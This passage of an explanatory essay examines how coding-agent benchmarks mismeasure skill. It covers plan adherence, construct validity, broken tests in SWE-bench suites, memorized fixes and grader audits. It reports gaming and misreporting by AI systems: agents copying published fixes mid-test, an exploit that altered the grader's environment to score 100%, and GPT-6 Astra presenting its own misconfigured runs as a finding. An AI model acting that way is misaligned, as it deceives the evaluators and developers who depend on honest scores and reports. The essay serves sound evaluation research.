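Long coding tasks need planning. In the simulated company of *SWE-CoWork*, described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 often failed to follow up after a colleague asked it to wait, which looks like a failure to plan. But a pass rate doesn't measure how well an agent plans. An agent may pass a task after a well-ordered investigation, a lucky guess or 40 rounds of trial and error, and it may fail because of a typo at the end of an excellent plan.

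Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, looked at the work itself. They examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a repair harness, on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The harness normally tells the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers labelled each action with the phase it belonged to, and calculated three scores:

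- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run.
- Order is the share of the planned phases that first appear in the right order.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so extra kinds of work lower it.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits has skipped two of the four phases. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its overall score is about 0.63.

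All four models solved fewer tasks on SWE-bench Verified when the researchers removed the plan from the prompt. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four. But successful runs did not always follow the plan more closely than failed ones. They followed it significantly more closely for two of the models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-5 mini, the failed runs followed it slightly more closely, though the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction step on easy bugs and did it on hard ones, which is reasonable, but skipping the step lowers the score for following the plan.

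Models also solved some tasks only without the plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the model with the plan wrote a test to reproduce the bug, as instructed, but the test was wrong, and the model kept changing its patch to try to pass it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and fixed the bug. They suspect that the model may have seen the fix in training.

These scores measure whether an agent follows someone else's plan, not whether it can make a good one, and an agent gets credit for looking at files even if it reads the wrong one. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring planning. Its rubric compares code with the plan the code's author wrote and checks for missing, mismatched or unplanned features. However, the rubric applies to code for evaluating agents, not to bug fixes, and code that faithfully follows a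 bad plan could still score well.

To test planning more directly, researchers could have the agent write its plan before it edits anything, then give the plan to a second agent that stays the same throughout the study. If the second agent solved more tasks with plans from the first agent's new version than with plans from its old version, the plans would have improved. The plans would have to leave out the patch, or the test would mostly measure whether the first agent had already fixed the bug.

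## Assigning skills to suites and testing the assignment

A developer who takes a higher score as evidence of better debugging assumes that the tasks require debugging. Reading the tasks is a good first check, but people can misjudge what a task requires, and an agent may solve it in an unexpected way. The scores provide further evidence about what the tasks require.

The skill that people take a score to measure is its construct. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score that way. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Four kinds of evidence matter most for coding suites:

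- Content validity is about whether the tasks cover the skill. SWE-bench Verified covers small Python bug fixes well, but it contains few feature requests, so it has poor content validity as a measure of software engineering in general.
- Convergent validity is about whether different measures of one skill agree. Versions 2.1 and 4 of Terminal-Bench, which put SWE-2 and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders, converge poorly on those two models.
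- Discriminant validity is about whether a measure agrees less with measures of other skills. If a repair suite ranked agents exactly as a history quiz did, it would be doubtful that the suite measured repair in particular.
- Predictive validity is about whether scores forecast results elsewhere. A repair score has it if agents with higher scores also get more of their fixes accepted by real maintainers.

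*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) gives a coding example of poor convergence. Four models made five attempts at each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Mehta compared how often they submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the tests.

| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% |
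| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% |

On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch on all five attempts, and none passed. The wrong patches for a task tended to resemble one another, which suggests that the model kept misreading the bug in the same way. A measure can therefore give the same result on every run without measuring the skill well.

Gemini's lead over GPT-5 in passing runs is only six points on 50 tasks and could well be luck, but the gap between GPT-5's two rates is far too large to be luck. Leaderboards already report the share of runs that passed. Mehta is concerned about companies that use agents on new bugs, where there is often no trustworthy test and only finished work is easy to count.

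### What suite makers say they measure

Testing whether a suite measures a skill is hard if its makers haven't named the skill. Berndt and colleagues looked for a named skill in the papers and posts that introduced the nine coding suites in their study. They left out FrontierSWE because its blog post had too little information. They found a named skill for only two of the other eight suites, so they inferred the skills for the remaining six from the tasks.

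| Suite | Skill | Stated or inferred | What the tasks require |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | Stated | Large changes to existing projects |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software engineering | Stated | Resolving GitHub issues in nine languages |
| SWE-Atlas | Software engineering | Inferred | Answering questions about code, writing tests, refactoring |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software development | Inferred | Changing a project to resolve an issue |
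| FrontierCode | Coding | Inferred | Writing changes that a maintainer would merge |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Bug fixing | Inferred | Resolving issues that involve images or video |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line use | Inferred | Completing tasks in a terminal |
| Vibe Code Bench | Web development | Inferred | Building web applications from descriptions |

One researcher read the papers and chose the labels, with help from a language model, and another reader might have chosen differently. For example, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Multimodal both take their tasks from GitHub issues, but one is labelled "software engineering" and the other "bug fixing". The stated labels aren't much more precise. An agent that improved at building features for DeepSWE and one that improved at fixing bugs for SWE-bench Multilingual could both be described as better at software engineering.

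The suites also reduce these broad skills to very few numbers. Seven of the eight report a pass rate. Vibe Code Bench reports how many browser workflows succeed in each finished application, where success means that at least 90% of a workflow's steps work. FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas also report scores that a language model assigns using rubrics. A single pass rate could be enough for a narrow skill, but using one to measure software engineering requires evidence that the tasks cover the whole field.

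Berndt and colleagues then checked what else the suites record about each task. They could do this for seven suites, after also leaving out FrontierCode. Six record the software project, four the programming language and only two the difficulty. These details help show where a gain came from. Without the language, for example, a reader can't easily tell whether a ten-point gain came from the Python tasks, the Go tasks or both.

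The researchers say their findings don't show that any of the suites is invalid. They recorded what each suite claims and reports but didn't systematically audit how its makers had validated it, so there may be evidence they didn't count. A suite can also be an excellent test of a skill its makers never named, but anyone who uses its score to claim that an agent has that skill has to argue that the suite measures it.

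Vague constructs are common outside coding too. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% had a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) included evidence of construct validity, 35.2% included a comparison with other benchmarks for similar skills, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

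These figures are rough. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The sample predates most of today's coding suites, and only 5.7% of the benchmarks covered code generation. Still, the study by Berndt and colleagues suggests that newer coding suites are no clearer about what they measure.

Bean and colleagues recommend dividing a broad skill into parts and measuring each separately. Their example is GSM8K, a suite of grade-school word problems whose makers attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A wrong answer could come from weakness in either, so Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires.

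### Rating what each task requires

The simplest way to assign a skill to a suite is to accept the label its makers gave it. This assumes that the label fits nearly all the tasks and that agents fail mostly because they lack that skill. Both assumptions are doubtful for a broad label such as "software engineering".

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates individual tasks instead. Its collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and a language model rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. The amount of work matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one.

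The scales run from 0, for no demand, to "5+", and a rubric gives three example questions for each level. In a well-known psychology test, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale from how its success changed as the demands rose. They then compared abilities with demands to predict whether a model would succeed. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the task demands 4. The comparison can also explain the failure, unlike a benchmark's average score.

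Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks required skills other than the ones their makers named, or had too few tasks at some levels of difficulty. They also trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. It did better than programs that worked from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen in training. This is good evidence that the ratings measure something real, although some of their predictive power comes from how unusual, long or easy to guess a question is, which has little to do with the skills.

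Demand ratings also assume that agents solve a task the way the raters had in mind. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes a demand as what a fully competent solver must meet to answer correctly. A coding agent can sometimes avoid a demand, for example by writing a program that tries every possible answer to a mathematics problem. Code repair is also harder to rate than a short question, because the bug report may be two sentences long while most of the difficulty lies in the thousands of lines of code the agent has to search. Raters would have to look at the project as well as the report.

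### Finding skills in the scores

Factor analysis doesn't need anyone to label or rate the tasks. It starts from a table of many models' scores on many suites and looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. The simplest version has one general factor:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model *i*'s score on suite *j*, rescaled so that every suite has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's general ability, $g_i$, is scaled the same way. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly scores on the suite depend on that ability, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including luck and any skill that only this suite requires. The general factor explains a share $\lambda_j^2$ of the variation in scores on suite *j*, and the correlation between two suites is the product of their loadings.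 If three suites have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the general factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variation in their scores, or about 65% on average.

The method assumes that skills add up this simply and that the models are a suitable sample. Zhou and colleagues object that the resulting factors are hard to interpret and depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are included. The choice of models can have a large effect. Suppose a score is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to the suite, and that the specific skill has a standard deviation of five points. In a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones, general ability might have a standard deviation of 15 points, and would then explain 15² / (15² + 5²), or 90%, of the variation in scores. Among the few strongest models, it might have a standard deviation of only three points and explain 3² / (3² + 5²), or 26%.

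So the share of the variation that one general factor explains is not fixed, even for a single set of suites. Berndt and colleagues list an analysis of the factors behind coding agents' skills as future work.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to answering the question for other kinds of task. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable. They grouped the benchmarks by the skill or safety property that each claims to measure, then checked how well the benchmarks agreed in ranking the models. For knowledge, reasoning and comprehension, two benchmarks with different labels often agreed about as well as two with the same label. Summarization was the only capability that was distinct from the others.

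They also hid some of the individual answers for each pair of benchmarks and predicted which were right, first giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised the AUC by only 0.011 on average when one benchmark was for reasoning and the other for knowledge, and by 0.016 when both were for reasoning. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating two tests of reasoning.

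The method can still tell skills apart. Some safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it refuses harmless ones. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062 for pairs with one benchmark of each kind, compared with 0.021 for pairs in which both benchmarks tested refusal of harmful requests.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept. Benchmarks that use a language model as judge were especially likely to agree with one another. The coding suites FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas also use language models to apply rubrics, so if they rank agents alike, it may be partly because some agents write in a way that such judges prefer.

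Desai and colleagues tested no coding agents, and each of their tasks required a single response. Their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and general ability explains the most in samples this varied. They didn't remove its effect before comparing the labels, although they suggest doing so in future work. The study is strong evidence that labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" add little when comparing very unequal models, but it doesn't show whether finding a bug and fixing it are separate skills.

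### Two skills behind one pass rate

Suppose that to repair a bug, an agent has to locate the fault and then write the fix, and that its chance of writing the fix doesn't depend on how hard the fault was to locate. The pass rate is then the product of the two success rates. Two agents with opposite strengths can get the same score:

| | Locates the fault | Writes the fix | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
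| Agent A | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Agent B | 60% | 90% | 54% |

A developer who saw only the pass rates wouldn't know that A needs help with writing fixes and B with finding faults. A later gain would be just as hard to interpret, because a new harness could raise the pass rate to 72% by improving either A's fixes or B's searches from 60% to 80%.

The size of a gain is also a poor guide to how good a change is. Suppose the developer gives both agents a search tool that always finds the fault. Agent A's pass rate rises by six points, to 60%, while B's rises by 36 points, to 90%. The tool works perfectly in both, but a self-improvement loop running on A might discard it because a gain that small could be due to chance.

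Separate tests would resolve this. A researcher can test the fix alone by telling the agent where the fault is, and the search alone by asking only for the location and comparing the answer with the code that the human developers changed. However, knowing the location can reveal much of the diagnosis, and an agent that names a different file may still be right, because some bugs have valid fixes in more than one place.

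The separate scores also help check the assumption of independence. Suppose half the tasks are so easy that an agent always locates and fixes the fault, while on the other half it locates 80% of faults and can fix 20% of them. Overall, it locates 90% and can fix 60%, like agent A, but its pass rate is (100% + 16%) / 2, or 58%, instead of 54%. A pass rate above the product suggests that faults that are harder to locate also tend to be harder to fix. A pass rate far below it might mean that the agent has trouble combining the steps, for example because it has lost information from the search by the time it writes the fix.

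Some existing tests separate parts of a programmer's work. Besides its questions about code, SWE-Atlas has 90 tasks on writing tests and 70 on refactoring. It also labels some of its tasks as root-cause analysis, which is close to the search half of the example. But these tasks aren't stages of the same repairs, so multiplying their scores wouldn't predict a pass rate.

Mehta tested whether agents leave code alone when there is nothing to repair. The models received a bug report and a project in which the bug was already fixed. They edited the correct code on 60 to 90% of runs, and only GPT-5 regularly left it unchanged, on 40% of its runs. An ordinary repair suite can't reveal this weakness, because every task in it has something to fix. Newer models may do better, but a developer can only find out by running a test like this.

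### Does a general ability make skill labels unnecessary?

If one general ability predicts nearly every score, there may be little point in arguing about which skill a suite measures. A company choosing between a small model and a much larger one would lose little by ignoring the labels and comparing the models on one overall index. Desai and colleagues' results support this for knowledge and reasoning, where separate abilities hardly improved the predictions.

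But a correlation across models doesn't show what will happen when someone changes one agent. Tall people tend to weigh more than short people, yet an adult who gains weight doesn't get taller. Scores on different benchmarks probably rise together largely because developers improve many things at once, with larger models, more data and better training. A self-improvement loop may change only a search tool or the instructions for running tests, and there is no reason to expect such a change to raise every score.

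Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved most in models that work through a problem at length before answering. A developer who increased only the amount of reasoning would therefore expect larger gains in logical and quantitative reasoning than in knowledge.

More direct evidence comes from training. In the experiment by Pennino and colleagues described earlier, a small coding model improved greatly on GSM8K but got much worse at longer problems of the same type. Strong models tend to do well on both, so a comparison across models would not have predicted the decline.

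Changes to a prompt may also help with some tasks and hurt with others. Mehta told GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before editing any code, and its overall pass rate barely changed, from 44.4% to 44.0%. But the rate rose by four to six points on tasks from three of the projects, and fell by eight points on SymPy and ten on scikit-learn. With only ten tasks from each project, these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the overall score, and a developer could get the gains alone by giving the instruction only where it helps.

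A general index can also miss large differences between the strongest models, because other skills can matter more when models are close in general ability. Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's work. In the first round, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models' work was scored against the rubric used for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of it on average. They were also within two points of each other on Epoch AI's index in the comparison by Lee, so the index was a good guide in that round.

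In November the index was a much worse predictor of performance on the work tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared newer versions of the two models, which were roughly tied at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round met the standard for employees on any task.

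A 17-point gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that one number predicts nearly everything, at least among the best models. However, the tests cover a few kinds of work at a single organization, and people graded them. Another employer's tasks might favour Astra. The average also doesn't show which skill accounts for the gap, because each task combines several.

Individual tasks are more informative. Hong and colleagues found in the first round that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. GPT-6 Astra could still have received full marks on a suite that checked only whether the experiment's code ran.

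## Wrong grades and known answers

Even if every task in a suite requires the skill being measured, a higher score shows more of that skill only if the grades are correct and the agent had to work out the answers itself. In 2026, audits of the best-known code repair suites found hundreds of tasks that failed at least one of these conditions.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A grader can therefore err by rejecting a correct solution, which lowers the score, or by accepting a wrong one, which raises it.

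### How a grade goes wrong

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorts faulty repair tasks into four types:

| Fault | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | The tests accept only one way of writing the fix | Too low |
| Requirement unstated | The tests check for something the description leaves out | Too low |
| Tests too weak | The tests miss part of the job, so an incomplete fix passes | Too high |
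| Misleading description | The description points to behaviour that the tests reject | Too low |

A task called pylint-4551 has tests that are too strict. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, comes with a program that draws diagrams of other programs. A user asked for the diagrams to show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The developers' fix included a new helper function, `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, though the user's request doesn't mention it. An agent that writes the same function under another name has done what the user wanted, but it fails the task because the import fails.

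In sympy-18199, the tests check for things the description leaves out. The developers fixed three faults in one pull request to `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that finds values of *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The task describes only one of these faults, that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

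Dan and colleagues give examples of the other two faults. In one task, the agent has to add a cache, which stores results for reuse, but the tests cover only error handling, so a cache that never stores or finds anything would pass. In another, according to the description, a function receives one element of a web page, but the test gives it the whole document.

Weak tests can hide serious mistakes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents a way to strengthen the tests in repair suites and examines 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. The logic was wrong in 46 of them, and another 29 fixed the main case but missed related ones.

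Suite makers often check a grader by running the reference patch, which should pass, and an empty patch, which should fail. This catches broken set-ups but not overly strict tests. For example, the reference patch for pylint-4551 passes because it contains `get_annotation`, which the tests require.

Answer keys can also cause errors in mathematics, as when a checker expects 1/2 and rejects 0.5. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used answer checkers by rewriting answers without changing their meaning. Any rejection of a rewritten correct answer must then be a mistake, so nobody has to judge it by hand.

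### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the suite's 500 tasks. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 49, checked for unstated behaviour in 26, and had other problems in seven. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole suite. But even if all the other tasks are sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the suite. A fair ceiling is therefore about 84%, the score of an agent that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one.

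When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, which left about three points of real room for improvement. By August the best score was 97.0%, or 485 tasks. Only 418 tasks are outside the faulty group, so the top-scoring agent must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

Some of these passes may be legitimate, because OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and an agent can sometimes guess a function's name from the project's naming conventions. But OpenAI found signs that models had seen the answers before. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1.

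OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later it published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their descriptions, tests and models' attempts. In one review of these tasks for OpenAI, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the suite). In a second review, five engineers judged each task independently before they saw the automated analysis, and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the suite was broken and withdrew its recommendation of it.

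Both figures could be too low, because neither group closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Whether a task counts as broken also depends on how much an agent should be able to infer. A programmer can often resolve a vague request by looking at nearby code. The investigating agents, which could search the project, called fewer tasks broken than the engineers did.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best agent's score of 80.3% includes at least 75 broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes, since they make a task easier. Weak tests were the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the suite, and the agents and researcher for 4.1%. Even without those tasks, both reviews found that about a quarter of the suite rejects correct work. An honest agent could therefore expect to score at most 75% to 77%, and the best score is 26 to 36 tasks above that.

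Agents can pass the remaining tasks by guessing what the tests require, by remembering the fix from training, or by looking it up during the evaluation. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published fixes on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the website that held the fixes, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, which lowered its score on the full suite by 15.6 percentage points. But it could still solve about two thirds of them without copying, so copying a fix doesn't prove that an agent lacked the skill to solve the task.

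### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues work at Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, and at Reflection AI. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. More than half of these 480 tasks had problems with the grading set-up, such as tests that ran out of memory. Another 212, or 29% of all 731 tasks, had tests that were too weak or descriptions that gave away the solution, left out a requirement or contradicted the tests. The 29% is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the categories differ and Dan and colleagues knew of OpenAI's audit.

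If a description lacked a requirement, they added it rather than changing the test, because changing the test would change what the task measures. A second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch then wrote a solution from the new description, and the repair counted only if that solution passed. In one task, the hidden test expected an application called `Sample.app` to appear as `Sample`, but the description didn't say to remove `.app`. No agent had solved the task, but all five systems they compared succeeded once the description included this requirement.

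On the 642 tasks in the repaired suite, the best agent scores 99.4%. Much of the apparent room for improvement on the old suite therefore wasn't real, at least for the strongest agents. The repair doesn't rule out memorization, however. The fixes for these tasks were public before developers trained the models, so the agents may have recalled some of them.

### Datacurve's audit and its own suite

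In May 2026 Datacurve, the startup that makes DeepSWE, compared its graders with those of SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random from each suite, had ten agents attempt each task three times, and asked a language model whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's grader accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

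These figures must be shares of all the attempts, although the wording suggests that the grader rejected 24% of the correct solutions. VentureBeat also reports that about a third of the verdicts were wrong, which matches the sum of the two figures, 32.5%. If 24% were the error rate among correct solutions and 8.5% the rate among wrong ones, the overall error rate would be at most 24%.

If 60% of the attempts were correct, the grader would have rejected 24 of every 60 correct solutions, or 40%, and accepted 8.5 of every 40 wrong ones, or about 21%. The reported score would be 60 − 24 + 8.5 = 44.5%, which is 15.5 points too low.

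Datacurve has a commercial interest in these results because they favour its own suite, but it published its data and the agents' attempts so others can check them. The comparison uses only 30 tasks from each suite and relies on a language model's judgement. Repeated attempts at a faulty task also tend to repeat the same error. OpenAI's later audit makes the general finding about SWE-Bench Pro believable, but not the exact rates.

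Other people soon found faults in DeepSWE. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of the 113 reference solutions through its own grader. Every one failed at first because Kim's computer lacked a component the graders needed. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, even when run alone. Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable, or some outside software had changed.

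Datacurve revised the suite in June. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the revision removed unreliable tests, accounted for changes in outside software and began grading each patch in a fresh environment. Most scores moved by less than four points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. The revision also changed how agents submit their work, so better grading may not explain the whole rise.

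*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to generate graders automatically, reports a more worrying result. Zhang and colleagues considered DeepSWE's graders the strongest they had examined, yet on 36 of 106 tasks the grader accepted an incomplete version of the reference patch. This is compatible with Datacurve's rate of 0.3%, because Datacurve looked at what agents happened to submit, while Zhang and colleagues submitted patches they had deliberately made incomplete. A grader can therefore have weaknesses that agents seldom run into by accident but that a deliberate search could find.

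### What maintainers would accept

A project may not want a patch even if it passes every test. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing.

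To make the adjustment, METR had the maintainers also review 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

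Only part of this gap is grading error. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests were plainly wrong to pass them. The maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Passing those patches is a grading error if the score is supposed to show that a patch is ready to merge, but not if it is only supposed to show that an agent can fix bugs.

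The study also put the models at a disadvantage by not giving them the comments and chance to revise that a human contributor normally gets. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a later one might do much better. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than test scores, but the result depended on which models the analysis included.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. Only one task had a patch that the tests rejected but a maintainer would merge. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that most of the often-failed tasks it reviewed were faulty. But METR didn't choose the patches at random, and 27 tasks are so few that the true rate of wrongful rejection could be close to 20%. METR's review of patches could also miss faults that OpenAI's review of tasks could catch, because a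 test can be unfair to some correct solutions even if the patch under review is bad for another reason.

### Testing for known answers

Contamination is a model's exposure to the tasks or their answers before the test. Public repair tasks are especially prone to it because their bug reports, discussions and fixes are online. Sometimes the task itself contains the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 review that found that, of one agent's successes on the original SWE-bench, 32.67% involved a leaked solution and 31.08% passed weak tests.

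**Asking the model to recall the task.** In its February audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the reference patch and 15 turns to vary its approach. One judge model rated how much each response revealed, another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

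All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the text of the bug report and the exact change to the code. Claude quoted a comment from the original file word for word. GPT-5.2 gave the developers' fix after receiving part of a sentence saying that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. Both the model's fix and the real one also checked for a missing password. This suggests that the model remembered the fix, because the hint didn't mention passwords, though any competent programmer could have guessed the username check.

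These cases prove exposure, but they don't show how much memory raised the scores, because OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model could recall. A failed probe doesn't prove that a task is uncontaminated, because a model may have learned something useful from it without being able to quote it. The same probes found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch.

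SWE-bench (2025) describes a script that removes comments from submitted patches and checks whether they contain the reference patch. The check takes little compute and needs no access to the model. But many fixes are only a few lines long, so two programmers could easily write the same one independently.

One way to check whether a model has memorized a benchmark is to test it on new problems of the same kind. Scale AI's GSM1K, from 2024, consists of about 1,200 new word problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model should do equally well on both sets if it has learned grade-school arithmetic, and worse on GSM1K if it has memorized GSM8K. Some model families, including Phi and Mistral, scored lower on GSM1K, but the strongest models of the time showed little difference.

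The comparison only works if the twin is as hard as the original. It also can't detect small effects. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in either set, the difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a two-point gap could easily be luck. A twin of a repair suite would take far more work to build, since each new task needs a project, a bug and a set of tests.

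A model can't have memorized a fix written after its training data ended. If it scores much higher on tasks from before that date than on later ones, memorization is a likely reason. LiveCodeBench records the release date of each programming problem so that researchers can make this comparison.

Newer tasks may also be harder, so the comparison needs a control. Suppose a model scores 70% on tasks from before its training cutoff and 55% on later ones, while a second model, whose training data covers both periods, scores 72% and 66%. The second model's six-point drop is a rough estimate of the change in difficulty, so memory would account for about nine points of the first model's 15-point drop. This assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores equally, and that the second model is as familiar with the newer fixes as with the older ones.

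None of these methods shows which individual passes came from memory. Recall probes come closest because they show which fixes a model can reproduce.

### Exploited graders

Agents sometimes pass by finding the published fix during the test or by exploiting the grader. Zhang and colleagues mention an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the agent could alter the environment in which the grader ran.

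How often agents look up the published fix varies widely by model. In Datacurve's audit, two Claude Opus models did so in more than 12% of their SWE-Bench Pro attempts, while two GPT models never did. A suite that allows this can therefore change how models rank as well as raise their scores.

Some scorers now void such attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* gives a passing attempt zero if it broke the rules, and publishes how often this happens. For FrontierCode, it uses a set of detection rules and a language model to find forbidden access to solutions. A detector can miss cases, so it is better to also make the exploit impossible. Dan and colleagues cut off the network during the attempt, then apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project and grade it there.

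### Remedies and what they cost

A suite can test models on problems they haven't trained on by regularly adding new, dated tasks. Dan and colleagues mention SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, which continuously collect issues from public projects. Automatic collection takes fairly little work, but it also brings in tests that developers wrote for one particular fix, which was the problem with pylint-4551. The protection is also temporary, because a task is new only to models whose training ended before it appeared.

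Newly written tasks have no published fix at first. Datacurve searched the projects used in DeepSWE and found no change resembling the suite's tasks as of June 2026. But it has published the suite with its solutions, so models trained later can learn from them.

Private tasks stay useful longer than public ones, and Cognition says it has no plans to release the FrontierCode tasks. To test the graders for the two errors that matter, it has each task's author submit a deliberately incomplete solution, which should fail, and a valid solution unlike the reference, which should pass. This is a good test, but it takes a lot of work. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, which comes to over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. By comparison, the 23 engineers who reviewed the SWE-Bench Pro tasks spent 404 hours.

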